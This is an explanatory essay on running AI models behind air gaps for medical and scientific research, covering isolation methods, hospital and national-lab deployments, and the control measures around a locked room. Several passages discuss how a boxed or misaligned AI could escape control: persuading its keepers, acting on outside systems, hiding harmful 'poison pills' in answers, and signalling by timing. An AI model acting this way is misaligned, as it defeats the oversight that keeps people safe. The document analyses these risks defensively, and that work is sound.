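# Airgapped AI for scientific research: what isolation and human checking can and cannot guarantee

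## What is an airgapped AI system, and what is it meant to prevent?

An airgapped AI system is an AI model that runs on computers with no connection to any outside network. Governments and utilities have long isolated their most sensitive computers this way, and some AI researchers have proposed doing the same with powerful models. The model would answer questions in print, and people would judge each answer before anyone acted on it. Scientific and medical research is a natural place to try this, because a researcher often needs an idea from the model and can do the rest without it.

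Suppose a hospital research group wants a drug for a rare inherited disease. The group installs a model on a rack of machines in a locked room. No network cable leaves the room, and the machines have no wireless hardware. A staff member carries in a drive with patient records, laboratory results and a few thousand papers. The group asks the model for a small molecule that would block the enzyme behind the disease. Some hours later, a printer in the room produces a page with a chemical structure, an argument for why the molecule should bind to the enzyme, a recipe for making it, and a guess at a safe dose. Nobody acts on the page until a chemist and a physician have both approved it. The chemist decides whether anyone could make the molecule and whether it resembles a known poison. The physician decides whether the idea deserves tests that might one day involve patients.

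The model in that room is an oracle, the term *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) uses for an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The printed page is its output channel, the route by which answers leave the isolated system. The chemist and the physician are the checkers, who decide whether an answer is sound enough to use.

### A missing cable or a software rule

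*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. In Shirey's example, a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room.

The wording doesn't rule out wireless connections, so a laptop on wi-fi would also qualify. In October 2022, participants on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets security rules for companies that issue website certificates, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, went further, expecting that nobody could overcome an air-gapped system's separation without physically tampering with it. This is a good test for the hospital. If an administrator at home could restore the link by changing a setting, the room has no air gap.

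A sandbox differs from an airgap. The definitions in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, all describe a controlled environment in which an untrusted program can reach only authorised resources. The program usually cannot reach the network or the file system, but the machine may still be physically connected to a network, with other software controlling what gets through.

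A developer who reports that a model had "no internet access" may mean either that the machine had no connection or that software blocked it from using the one it had. If the machine has no connection, somebody has to plug something in or carry something out to break the isolation. A software block can fail because of a mistake in the rule, or because an engineer granted a permission and later forgot about it, and a person in the room would not notice either failure. A model that can write and run code might also find the mistake itself.

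Commercial usage blurs the distinction further. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a trade guide, includes "logical" air gaps, in which systems share a network but are kept apart by encryption and rules about what each user may do. This may be a good form of isolation, the general term for any separation from outside systems. But the separation depends on software, and a hospital that buys it still has systems connected to a shared network.

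A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, is a middle option between having a person carry data and connecting a live cable. NIST's *Data Diode* gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for it, and NIST's *unidirectional gateway* explains that the hardware is physically unable to send anything back to the source network, while software on either side imitates the two-way exchanges that ordinary programs expect. A diode pointing inward could bring new papers to the hospital's model every night without letting patient records out through that line. If it pointed outward, it could deliver answers to the chemist's desk without letting an intruder send commands in, but anything else the model wrote would leave too. On a strict reading of Shirey, a diode breaks the air gap because it moves data without a person carrying it. Defence networks nonetheless rely on diodes to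 join systems with different levels of secrecy. For AI, the practical definition is the looser one, in which data crosses an air gap only when a person carries it or when it passes through a one-way device.

### Four dangers

People who want a model behind such a gap are afraid of quite different things.

One purpose of an airgap is to prevent theft and leaks. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommend airgapped models for national defence, critical infrastructure and research laboratories, mostly because a company that hosts a model in the cloud sees every question its customers send. They cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT and data-protection law, which limits where an organisation may send personal data. The hospital equivalent would be pasting a patient's records into a cloud chatbot. Running a model on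 the hospital's own machines would prevent that even if those machines were connected to the network, so the Samsung case is an argument for local models rather than for airgaps. An airgap also protects against theft over the network.

The thief may want the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, because whoever copies them has the model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for buildings that would protect weights, and the data passing through the model, against the most capable foreign states. The design relies on strict partitions and data diodes. RAND considers such a building unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. If the hospital runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters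 anybody can download, nobody needs to steal the weights. A thief may still want the patient records, or a copy of the model that the group has trained further on them, since that copy may have memorised parts of the records.

The danger can come from inside the system as well as outside it. The model might act on outside systems without permission, for example by sending a message, copying itself to another server, or breaking into a database that holds something it needs. This is no longer hypothetical, since several of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during cyberattacks in 2026. The cause could be misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, or a badly worded instruction that the model carried out too thoroughly. An airgap is meant to block these actions whatever the cause. Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems*,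 a security vendor's page, explains that malware spreading over the internet cannot infect a disconnected machine, and that an attacker cannot send it commands over the internet either, at least in theory. The same reasoning applies to a model that tries to reach outside systems over the internet from a disconnected machine.

An airgap is also a crude barrier rather than a clever one. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, thinks developers are more likely to succeed with what he calls "dumb" precautions, because an advanced AI might hack a sophisticated electronic lock but, without limbs, could not kick down a wall. This argument for physically disconnecting the system gets stronger as models become more capable.

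An air gap directly reduces the risk of theft and unauthorised action by removing the route that both need between the system and the outside world. The protection is imperfect because an employee can still carry data across on a drive. With the other two dangers, the harm comes through the answers the system is meant to release, for example on a printer, so the air gap does not stop it.

Misuse is the simpler of these. A model that can design a molecule to block one enzyme can perhaps design another to block an enzyme that a healthy person needs, and a member of staff could ask it to. The gap doesn't help once that person has the answer, and it may even make matters worse. A cloud provider can see every question, which Viggh and Tsagaratos count as a risk, but this also lets it notice a customer who keeps asking about poisons. Nobody outside the locked room sees the questions put to an airgapped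 model, so the hospital has to record who asked what and have someone other than the asker read the answers. That checker can stop a dangerous answer from going further, but neither the gap nor the checking protects against a checker who misuses the model.

An airgap does not prevent people from acting in good faith on a wrong or harmful answer. Suppose the proposed molecule does block the enzyme but also damages the liver after eight months. The model may have learned too little about livers, or, if it was misaligned, it may have proposed the molecule because of the damage. Armstrong worries about this second possibility, brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside. The answer would look the same in either case, even if the isolation worked perfectly, so only the chemist, the physician and any tests they order could keep the molecule from harming a patient. Isolation also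 doesn't change what a model has learned. Viggh and Tsagaratos list hidden biases that could sway decisions among the risks of cloud models, but an airgapped copy with the same weights has the same biases.

### From classified networks to boxed AI

The physical half of the idea comes from organisations with secrets to keep. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote a study for the US Air Force on multilevel security, the problem of letting one computer system hold secrets of several grades and serve people with different clearances. Shirey remarks that many of the problems Anderson called current still plagued information systems thirty-five years later. Using separate machines avoids the problem but is less convenient. An organisation keeps a "high side" for sensitive work and a "low side" that may connect to ordinary networks, and people move data between them under rules. Utilities, nuclear plants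 and railways adopted similar separations for the computers that run physical equipment, where they fear sabotage more than spying. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that classified American nuclear weapons systems remain on airgapped networks. It adds that these networks are not immune to attack and that the research computers around them are far from sealed. The office computer where someone loads the hospital's drive is the same kind of weak spot.

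The other half, confining the AI itself and communicating with it only by text, came from people thinking about machines much smarter than their makers, and their early conclusions were pessimistic. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that confinement could not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested a version of this by playing a confined AI against people who would earn $10 if they refused to let him out. By Armstrong's account, he talked his way out in three of five games. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence of how often real gatekeepers would give in, and the hospital's chemist is judging a molecule rather than a plea for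 release. But the games do show that limiting a channel to text does not by itself make it safe.

Armstrong drew a milder conclusion than Vinge. He grants that a boxed superintelligence could persuade its keepers, trick them, or become so useful that they would not dare to switch it off, but he still favors boxing it. A good physical box leaves social engineering (manipulating people into letting it out) as the only way to escape, which he counts as a definite achievement, and developers can add further controls. He also thinks a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe independent agent. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an agent, but they could all agree on an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. This seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on the answers being accurate, and nobody knows whether an answer about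 a new drug is accurate when the oracle first gives it.

The standard classification of boxing comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits with the name "Oracle AI". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants and is part of what researchers now call alignment. Boxing is a form of capability control. The table of his methods in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) describes it as "physical or informational containment", so it covers both a locked room and a narrow output channel. Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to alignment, never a replacement. *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises his view that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will at some point have to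 select the AI's motivations. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same series, gives the main reason, which is that an AI must interact with the world to be useful, so a useful box can never be fully closed. John Danaher's account of the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, adds that either kind of control must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the AI could have a decisive advantage over the people trying to impose it.

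*Superintelligence 13* quotes a less worried reviewer, Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug, at the power station if necessary. Cutting the power is a reasonable answer to a model that is attacking other computers, but it does nothing for patients who have already taken a drug that an airgapped model helped develop. The reading group's notes also raise the worry that boxing only delays the danger, because someone less careful will build an AI without a box and overtake the careful developers. They add, however, that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one if people ask it for the right things.

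The hospital is betting on that last possibility, with a model well short of superintelligence. It needs one good molecule and a way to avoid being hurt by the bad ones, which doesn't require the model to be aligned in every respect. Whether the bet is sensible depends on whether the isolation holds against thieves, careless staff and the model itself, and whether a chemist and a physician can tell a good answer from a bad one on a printed page.

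## How useful is a model without a network in science and medicine?

Isolating a model is worth the trouble only if the model can still do useful work. That depends mostly on what each task needs from outside the isolated system.

| What the task needs | Examples | Without a network |
|---|---|---|
| Only material already in the room | Reading a scan or a patient record, proposing a hypothesis, designing a molecule, writing a proof or a program | Works |
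| Current literature | Finding out whether another group has already tried to block the enzyme | Works from a carried-in copy, which goes out of date |
| A live database | Looking up gene sequences, or this week's reports of a drug's side effects | Works from a copy if the database changes slowly, otherwise lost |
| Control of instruments | Testing the molecule and choosing the next test from the result | Lost, unless people run the test and carry the result back in |

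For much of the work the hospital wants done, a model needs only the material it is given. *Claude accelerates protein design*, a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example. Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files from NMR and LC-MS, which chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. With a two-sentence prompt, it finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. This is one case, chosen by the company that sells the model, and the hospital can't download Claude. But the files contained the evidence the task needed, so an equally good model with the right software installed could do the same analyses without a network.

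Literature is harder to supply. A team can carry in thousands of papers, or a cached copy of a large part of the web, but the model can't look up a paper nobody thought to bring. For a rare disease, the only relevant paper may be a case report published last month.

Small mistakes in retrieving database records can also ruin a result. In a post on agents in biology, Anthropic gives the example of taking coordinates from the wrong version of a reference genome, which can invalidate everything a researcher concludes from them. Other examples are mixing records from two sequence collections and treating partial genomes as complete. A connected model can make these mistakes too. A carried-in copy with a clear version label might prevent some of them, but if the staff copy the wrong version, the model cannot fetch the right one.

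### Two hospital systems

The best-documented isolated system in medicine runs at University Hospital Bonn. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built it and what the hospital's radiologists thought of it. The model was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, which the team compressed to run on one server with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors. It processed only text, so the radiologists still read the scans themselves.

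Nowak and colleagues split the server's software into three zones. The first receives requests from the hospital's internal network. The second holds the model and the chat program and has no route to any outside network. The third is optional and allows a few named exceptions, such as the query that checks a user's login against the hospital's staff directory. Firewall rules on the host machine block any outgoing connection that nobody has explicitly allowed (default-deny). Automated tests check that public addresses can't be reached from inside, and a kill switch stops the software if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The team took these precautions because running a model locally doesn't by itself prevent data from leaving. The downloaded weights, or any of the open-source packages around them, could contain hidden code that sends patient records out.

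This is software isolation, not an air gap. The server is wired to the hospital's network, staff can also reach it through a VPN (an encrypted connection from elsewhere), and an administrator could open a route by editing a rule. The difference hardly matters for judging usefulness, because the model could not consult the internet, and neither could a model behind a real air gap.

Getting permission took as much organising as the engineering. The data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days, and the information security officer asked for a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that the hospital collected no usage statistics to monitor staff. That condition is reasonable but hard to reconcile with recording who asked what, which the hospital would need to do if it were worried about misuse. Every user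 also had to complete a course on AI before logging in.

In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents (doctors still training in the specialty), used the system in their daily work for one week. They chose freely from ten ready-made prompts and afterwards rated each one from 0 to 10. They also reported critical errors, meaning inventions, omissions or false statements that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected.

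| Task | Users who reported on it | Median quality | Users who saw a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Applying radiology guidelines | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Putting a CT report into a standard structure | 5 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Suggesting diagnostic codes | 9 | 8.0 | 1 |
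| Correcting the content of a report | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Drafting an email | 5 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Drafting a conclusion from findings | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks a supplied text than when it produces something new, such as a conclusion. Their pilot is weak evidence for this. Restructuring a CT report is reworking a supplied text, yet one user in five saw a critical error there, a slightly higher share than the three in sixteen for conclusions. The top score, for translation, comes from two people. The radiologists also had to notice the errors themselves, and no independent panel checked the output, so a zero in the table may only mean that nobody caught an error. The conclusion is still plausible, and it would be bad news for the hospital with the rare disease, since asking for a new molecule is a very open-ended request.

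The result for diagnostic codes matters more for a plan in which people check every answer, because even a model that runs well adds little if checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Users rated this task's potential at 9 out of 10, one of the highest ratings, but said that checking the suggested codes saved little time compared with looking them up by hand. The median saving was three and a half minutes.

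The system ran well. It started answering after about three seconds and wrote roughly 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Users gave it median ratings of 10 for stability and 7 for speed, and the monitoring software detected no outside connection. The platform is now a permanent service for a hospital with more than 10,000 employees.

A psychiatric system from Chicago has a stronger claim to isolation on paper. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) tested a system they call MIND on questions about escitalopram, a common antidepressant. MIND uses small open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each question, it searches a store of patient leaflets and reference pages from seven sources, including the US Food and Drug Administration, and answers from the passages it finds. Work like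 this can be done without a network if a copy of the documents is carried in.

Hish and colleagues say that all of MIND's computation happens on "air-gapped" servers with complete network isolation. But in the same paragraph, they say that administrators and clinicians connect remotely through ngrok, a service that makes a local machine reachable over the internet, and that the system can send work to Groq, a cloud company. A machine that people can reach over the internet is not airgapped under any definition in use, so MIND is better evidence about small local models than about air gaps.

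A psychiatrist on the team wrote 50 questions. MIND answered 38 and responded that no answer was available for the other 12. It generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, a medical model trained on peer-reviewed literature, answered all 50. An automated grader scored the three models on the 38 questions MIND had answered, and MIND ranked first for accuracy, clarity, completeness, nuance, safety and referring patients to a doctor when appropriate.

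Ten psychiatrists compared MIND with ChatGPT without knowing which model had written each answer, and they graded MIND less favorably than the automated grading had. They rated MIND's answers accurate 71.6% of the time, against 78.9% for ChatGPT. MIND did better on completeness, at 70.3% against 56.3%, and the two were level on safety, at about 84% each. The psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT's answer 57.6% of the time. They agreed with one another only slightly, and the comparison left out the questions MIND couldn't answer, so it overstates MIND's usefulness to a patient who needs those answers. Still, on a narrow subject and with answers from mid-2025, a model small enough for one office machine came close to a commercial chatbot. The gap between the automated grades and the psychiatrists' is also a reason to distrust any claim for a medical model that rests on automated grading alone.

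### Closed networks at national laboratories

In the February 2026 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos base their argument on security rather than performance. They include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, among the dangers of cloud services. An air gap limits what such instructions can achieve, although a paper brought into the isolated system could still contain them. Their abstract gives no figures on how well an airgapped model does scientific work.

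Such figures are also missing for the most prominent scientific deployment. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and was the 19th-fastest computer in the world. Researchers from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share it. They plan to use it to study how plutonium ages and to build safeguards against biological threats, among other things. Los Alamos credits the machine with advances in materials, disease treatment and energy grids in its first year of operation, but the announcement reports no findings by o3 on the classified network, possibly only because of secrecy. Outsiders can learn from Venado that a closed network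 can host a frontier model, but they can learn very little about how useful the model is there.

Governments can also get closed models that other users can't. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight American companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to deploy their frontier AI on the Defense Department's classified networks. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute with the administration, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that its model Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of a toolkit from the software company Palantir. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department's Claude worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. So even a buyer with a frontier model on an isolated network may get less from it than a company that lets the same model run code and search for hours.

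### What the missing network costs

A hospital has no such bargaining power. The companies behind the best closed models don't give their weights to ordinary customers, so most users who want to run a model without a network have to choose an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

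A four-month lag matters little to a group that expects to spend years on a drug. The hospital probably falls further behind because it is slow to replace its models. The Bonn radiologists tested DeepSeek-R1 in July 2025, and when Nowak and colleagues wrote up the results in 2026, they called it "a past model" and recommended smaller, newer ones that would run faster on the same server. An institution that must take a system through a board, two security reviews and a works council will not replace its model every four months, although Bonn did design its security so that the model can be replaced without changing the rest. Model size is another limit, because Epoch's estimate is for the best open-weight models, while MIND uses small ones that fit on a single graphics card.

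A model's knowledge also stops at the end of its training, and a disconnected model can't search for newer information. For example, Bonn's guideline prompts refer to particular editions of radiology guidelines, one of them from 2017, and will keep doing so until somebody edits them. Diagnostic codes pose a similar problem. The standard list, ICD-10, has more than 15,000 codes, and models that work from memory tend to mix up versions of it or invent codes that look right. Nowak and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a validated code database. The hospital could copy one onto the isolated system, as long as a named person is responsible for replacing it when the codes change.

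Some knowledge was never on the internet, and a laboratory has to add it by hand whether or not the model has a connection. The three weapons laboratories have built a prototype of a model trained across their separate sites. Si Hammond, a program director quoted in Sandia Lab News (2025), says that their parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, will need to "consistently retrain" models on its classified data. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Los Alamos physicists and Nvidia gave 1.3 million documents on inertial confinement fusion, which compresses fuel until its atoms fuse, to a model called Prospero. Another model then wrote 33,000 test questions, and the laboratory's experts reviewed 600 of them and kept 450. This method needs no live connection once the documents are in place, but it takes scarce experts away from their own work.

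The most serious scientific drawback of a disconnected model is that it cannot run an experiment and learn from it. In the ultimate test planned for Prospero, it would design a new fusion experiment, scientists would carry it out, and they would then ask Prospero to improve on the result. An airgapped model could take part in this cycle only if someone carried each result back into the room.

Biology shows how much depends on laboratory testing. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's scientists used Claude to look for bacterial and viral versions of vaults, hollow structures in animal and plant cells whose purpose is unknown. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Claude helped choose 44 genes that might produce them. When the scientists put the genes into bacteria, fifteen yielded soluble proteins that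 could be purified, and seven of those formed structures resembling vaults. Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments. All 44 genes would have looked equally convincing on a printed list, and only the laboratory work identified the seven whose proteins formed these structures.

An air gap currently disrupts this cycle less than it seems to, because people do most of the laboratory work for connected models too. It mainly adds the time needed to type up a result and carry it in, which is short next to a week of growing cells. Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who co-founded a company that builds AI for laboratories, told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that AI is "still incapable" where a physical step is involved, although he sees progress in connecting it to equipment. If robots take over more of the laboratory work, an air gap will become a greater disadvantage.

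### What people put in

A dispute over another of Anthropic's biological results shows how hard it can be to say what a model contributed and what people gave it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced that Claude had made a discovery involving reverse transcriptases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and some are standard tools in biotechnology.

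*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 Claude agents ran in parallel for 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, examined some 3,500 candidates more closely and narrowed them to 20. An agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA next to the gene for one candidate, which came from a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new enzyme family ART. Nobody yet knows what it does, and no one has shown that it can edit genes.

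Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published, but had used Claude heavily. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article that also ran in The Irish Times under this title, reports that Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes with the model. Claude could also read parts of his Google Drive and his Slack messages, he told a reporter in an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He suspected that his findings might have reached a later model through training.

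Anthropic denies this. The company told the New York Times that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre told CNN, in comments reproduced in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he couldn't show his work had been taken. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. When the vault results appeared in November, he again pointed to an overlap with work he had done using Claude, and Anthropic again denied any influence.

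His more modest complaint has better support than the suspicion about training. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and gave the agents five examples of it. They did not publish their exact prompts. Mestre says other experts had already computed the dataset the agents searched. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and describes such models as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The enzymes weren't entirely new either. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the underlying reverse transcriptase, and a 2023 patent filing by a company Mestre once advised included the ones he had found. Anthropic's claim is that Claude recognised that the repeats and a neighbouring gene belong with the enzyme. Mestre says his group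 had worked that out more than a year earlier.

The agents' work was still not trivial. Yoon and colleagues say the session records show that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they traced this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated sequences. If so, Claude noticed the pattern by reasoning over supplied material, the kind of work that losing a network connection affects least. We can't tell from the records whether something in training had made the model more likely to treat this pattern as interesting. Only Anthropic could answer that, by letting an outside examiner inspect its training data.

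An airgapped version of the same project would have been easier to audit in one respect, because everything the model received after training would be on the drives that people carried in, and an examiner could list it. As with patient records, keeping the work on a local model would also have spared Mestre from worrying about where his drafts went.

The search could also have run behind an air gap, given a copy of the protein database and a lot of computing power. The agents processed about 210 million tokens. At 25 tokens a second, a single conversation on the Bonn server would take 97 days to write that many. The actual time would be much shorter, because models read faster than they write and the server can handle several requests at once, but a hospital with one machine would still wait much longer than 21 hours.

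An airgapped agent would have found the supporting evidence harder to get. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's scientists say the AI independently retrieved raw data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA produced in an infected microbe. The data showed that the infected cells made large amounts of RNA from the repeats. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year before and told Claude about it, which is one of the overlaps that struck him. An airgapped agent could have spotted the repeats, but it couldn't have fetched the 2022 data. It would have had to print a request and wait for somebody to agree that the data was worth carrying in.

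## How is an isolated system built, and what does it cost to run?

Someone has to approve every file that goes into an isolated system and every page that comes out. Most of the engineering prevents anything from crossing another way. The hospital with the rare disease wouldn't have to invent much of this, because governments, AI companies and the radiology team in Bonn already use most of the parts.

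### From the drive to the printer

A technician first uses an internet-connected computer to download the open-weight model, the programs that run it, and the papers and databases it will use. The technician then computes a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the one the developer published. This comparison doesn't protect against an intruder if the published checksum comes from the same web page as the file, because the intruder could have replaced both. Even a reliable match shows only that nobody altered the file on the way, not that the original was harmless, which is why Bonn's team also guarded against code hidden in the weights and software packages. Some older file formats for weights can run a program when a computer opens them, so the hospital should insist on a format that holds only numbers and their labels.

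The technician then copies everything to a new drive, scans it for malware on a separate machine and carries it into the room. Converting the papers to plain text during this transfer removes any scripts inside them, but not instructions that an attacker has written into the prose. The drive should never come out. If someone borrows it a month later to take a presentation back to the office, anything the isolated machines have written to it leaves the room too.

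A model that writes code will sometimes need a software package that isn't already on the system. OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. It used to let some of them get missing packages through Artifactory, an outside company's product for supplying them. This is convenient, but it connects the model to a system outside its sandbox. The hospital instead has to choose its packages in advance and carry in any it forgot.

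The room holds a server for the model, a terminal for typing questions, a machine for reading drives, and a printer. Removing the server's network cable protects against both intruders and the model, but other connections are easy to overlook. Many office printers have built-in wi-fi. Most servers contain a small second computer for remote administration, often with its own network port. A contractor who plugs that port into the wall, even just during installation, connects the room to the hospital's network.

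The room also needs sandboxes, so that a program the model writes to analyse laboratory files can't alter the log or read another patient's records. Programs in an ordinary sandbox share the machine's kernel, the core software that controls the hardware, so one flaw in the kernel can expose everything on the machine. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer with its own kernel.

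TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an article by the head of the software vendor Coder, describes a scale published in March 2026 that grades such barriers from 0 to 4. A barrier gets a 1 if the program inside can ignore it, and a 2 if the program can't bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it. It gets a 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it once it is in place, and a 4 if it is structural. Bonn's firewall rules would probably get a 2, while a missing cable seems to be a 4.

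Once the machines are disconnected, a thief needs someone to enter the room, so the hospital must also control the door. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that nobody at an AI developer have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a reason and gets it for a limited time. The same rule could work for a locked room, with two people entering together and leaving their phones outside. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, the policy researcher Onni Aarne proposes tamper-evident cameras and access logs, linked to evidence of which components are running, so that outsiders can check the state of a data center. A hospital could give its data protection officer a simpler version of this. But two-person rules fail when the second person approves without looking. NVIDIA warns that programmers who approve an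 AI agent's actions all day get used to saying yes, and a colleague who has countersigned dozens of routine visits is probably no more attentive.

The physician who wants the molecule fills in a request with her name, the purpose, the files the model may read and the form the answer should take. A second person approves the request, and an operator types it in. This makes misuse by staff harder and keeps patient records away from the model unless a question requires them. After each question, the operator clears the model's working files so that it can't leave notes for a later session. The procedure is weakest at follow-up questions, because an operator who finds an answer unclear may type "what about a lower dose?" and get an answer to a question that nobody approved.

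A separate program turns the answer into a page. It accepts only plain characters and draws the molecule itself from the model's written description, so the model has no control over fonts, spacing or margins. It numbers the page, prints it, and saves an identical copy in a log that the model can't change. The chemist and the physician read the page and sign it, and only signed pages leave. The numbering reveals a missing page, and the log lets an investigator find out later what the model wrote. A colleague could still copy out the recipe before the page is signed, for example on a Friday when the chemist is away until Monday.

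Updates come in by the same route as the original model, with the same checks. Delaying them is risky even though nobody on the internet can attack the machines, because the virtual machines inside the room also have flaws, which a capable model could find without internet access. Failed hardware has to be kept in the room or destroyed there. A broken disk may still hold readable patient records, so the hospital can't return it to the manufacturer under warranty. Printers often have storage as well. An engineer repairing a machine shouldn't connect a diagnostic laptop that has been on another customer's network.

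### What paper stops

An outward data diode would be quicker than a printer and would also keep intruders out, but the hospital has reasons to prefer paper. A printed page can't run code, as a file can when a computer opens it. A person can also inspect the whole of a printed page, whereas a document file can contain hidden text, comments or macros. A page set in plain type can hide little except in the choice of words.

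Paper also limits how much data can leave the system, which protects model weights well but barely protects patient records. Bonn's model has 671 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each and 3,000 characters to a page, printing them would take more than 100 million pages, so stealing the model this way is impractical. A patient's diagnosis and address, however, fit on one line. Because its model is open-weight, the hospital cares mainly about the records. Capping the length of each answer reduces the volume further but still gives records little protection.

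These advantages last only while the answer stays on paper. The chemist will want the molecule in her design software, so somebody will have to type it in or scan it.

Typing introduces mistakes. Chemists often write a molecule in SMILES, a notation that uses a line of letters and symbols. One extra "@" can turn part of the molecule into its mirror image, and mirror-image drugs can behave very differently in the body. The printing program could add the molecular formula and weight to the page, and the chemist's software could recompute both from what she typed. This would catch a missing atom but not a mirror image, which has the same formula and weight, so she would also have to compare the drawings.

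Scanning avoids most of the typing but brings back some of the risks that paper was meant to prevent. Someone can scan a printed program and run it. A QR code can hold a web address that a person can't read but a phone will open. If an AI office assistant summarises the scan, any instructions on the page reach a system with a network connection. The hospital can forbid barcodes and keep scans away from other AI tools, but it can't forbid code if it wants the model's statistical work, so someone who understands the code has to read it before it runs.

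Some answers are too long to transfer on paper. A chemist can retype one molecule, or perhaps twenty, but not a ranked list of 50,000 candidates. The team would have to let the model narrow the list inside the room, and would see only the candidates it kept.

### RAND's data center

The hospital's locked room would probably not stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND's August 2026 design is for operators who must expect an attack by one. It describes secure inference data centers, which are facilities built to run trained models and are meant to meet Security Level 5, the highest of the five levels in RAND's earlier report on protecting model weights.

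Partitioning divides the system into realms, so that an intruder who breaks into the part that receives questions, for example, doesn't also reach the weights. Besides data diodes, the design relies on formally verified protocols wherever realms have to exchange data. Formal verification proves mathematically that a protocol meets its specification on every input, whereas an ordinary test checks only a sample of inputs. The proof covers only what the specification covers, so if the specification doesn't mention how long an operation takes, the proof doesn't rule out someone signalling by timing.

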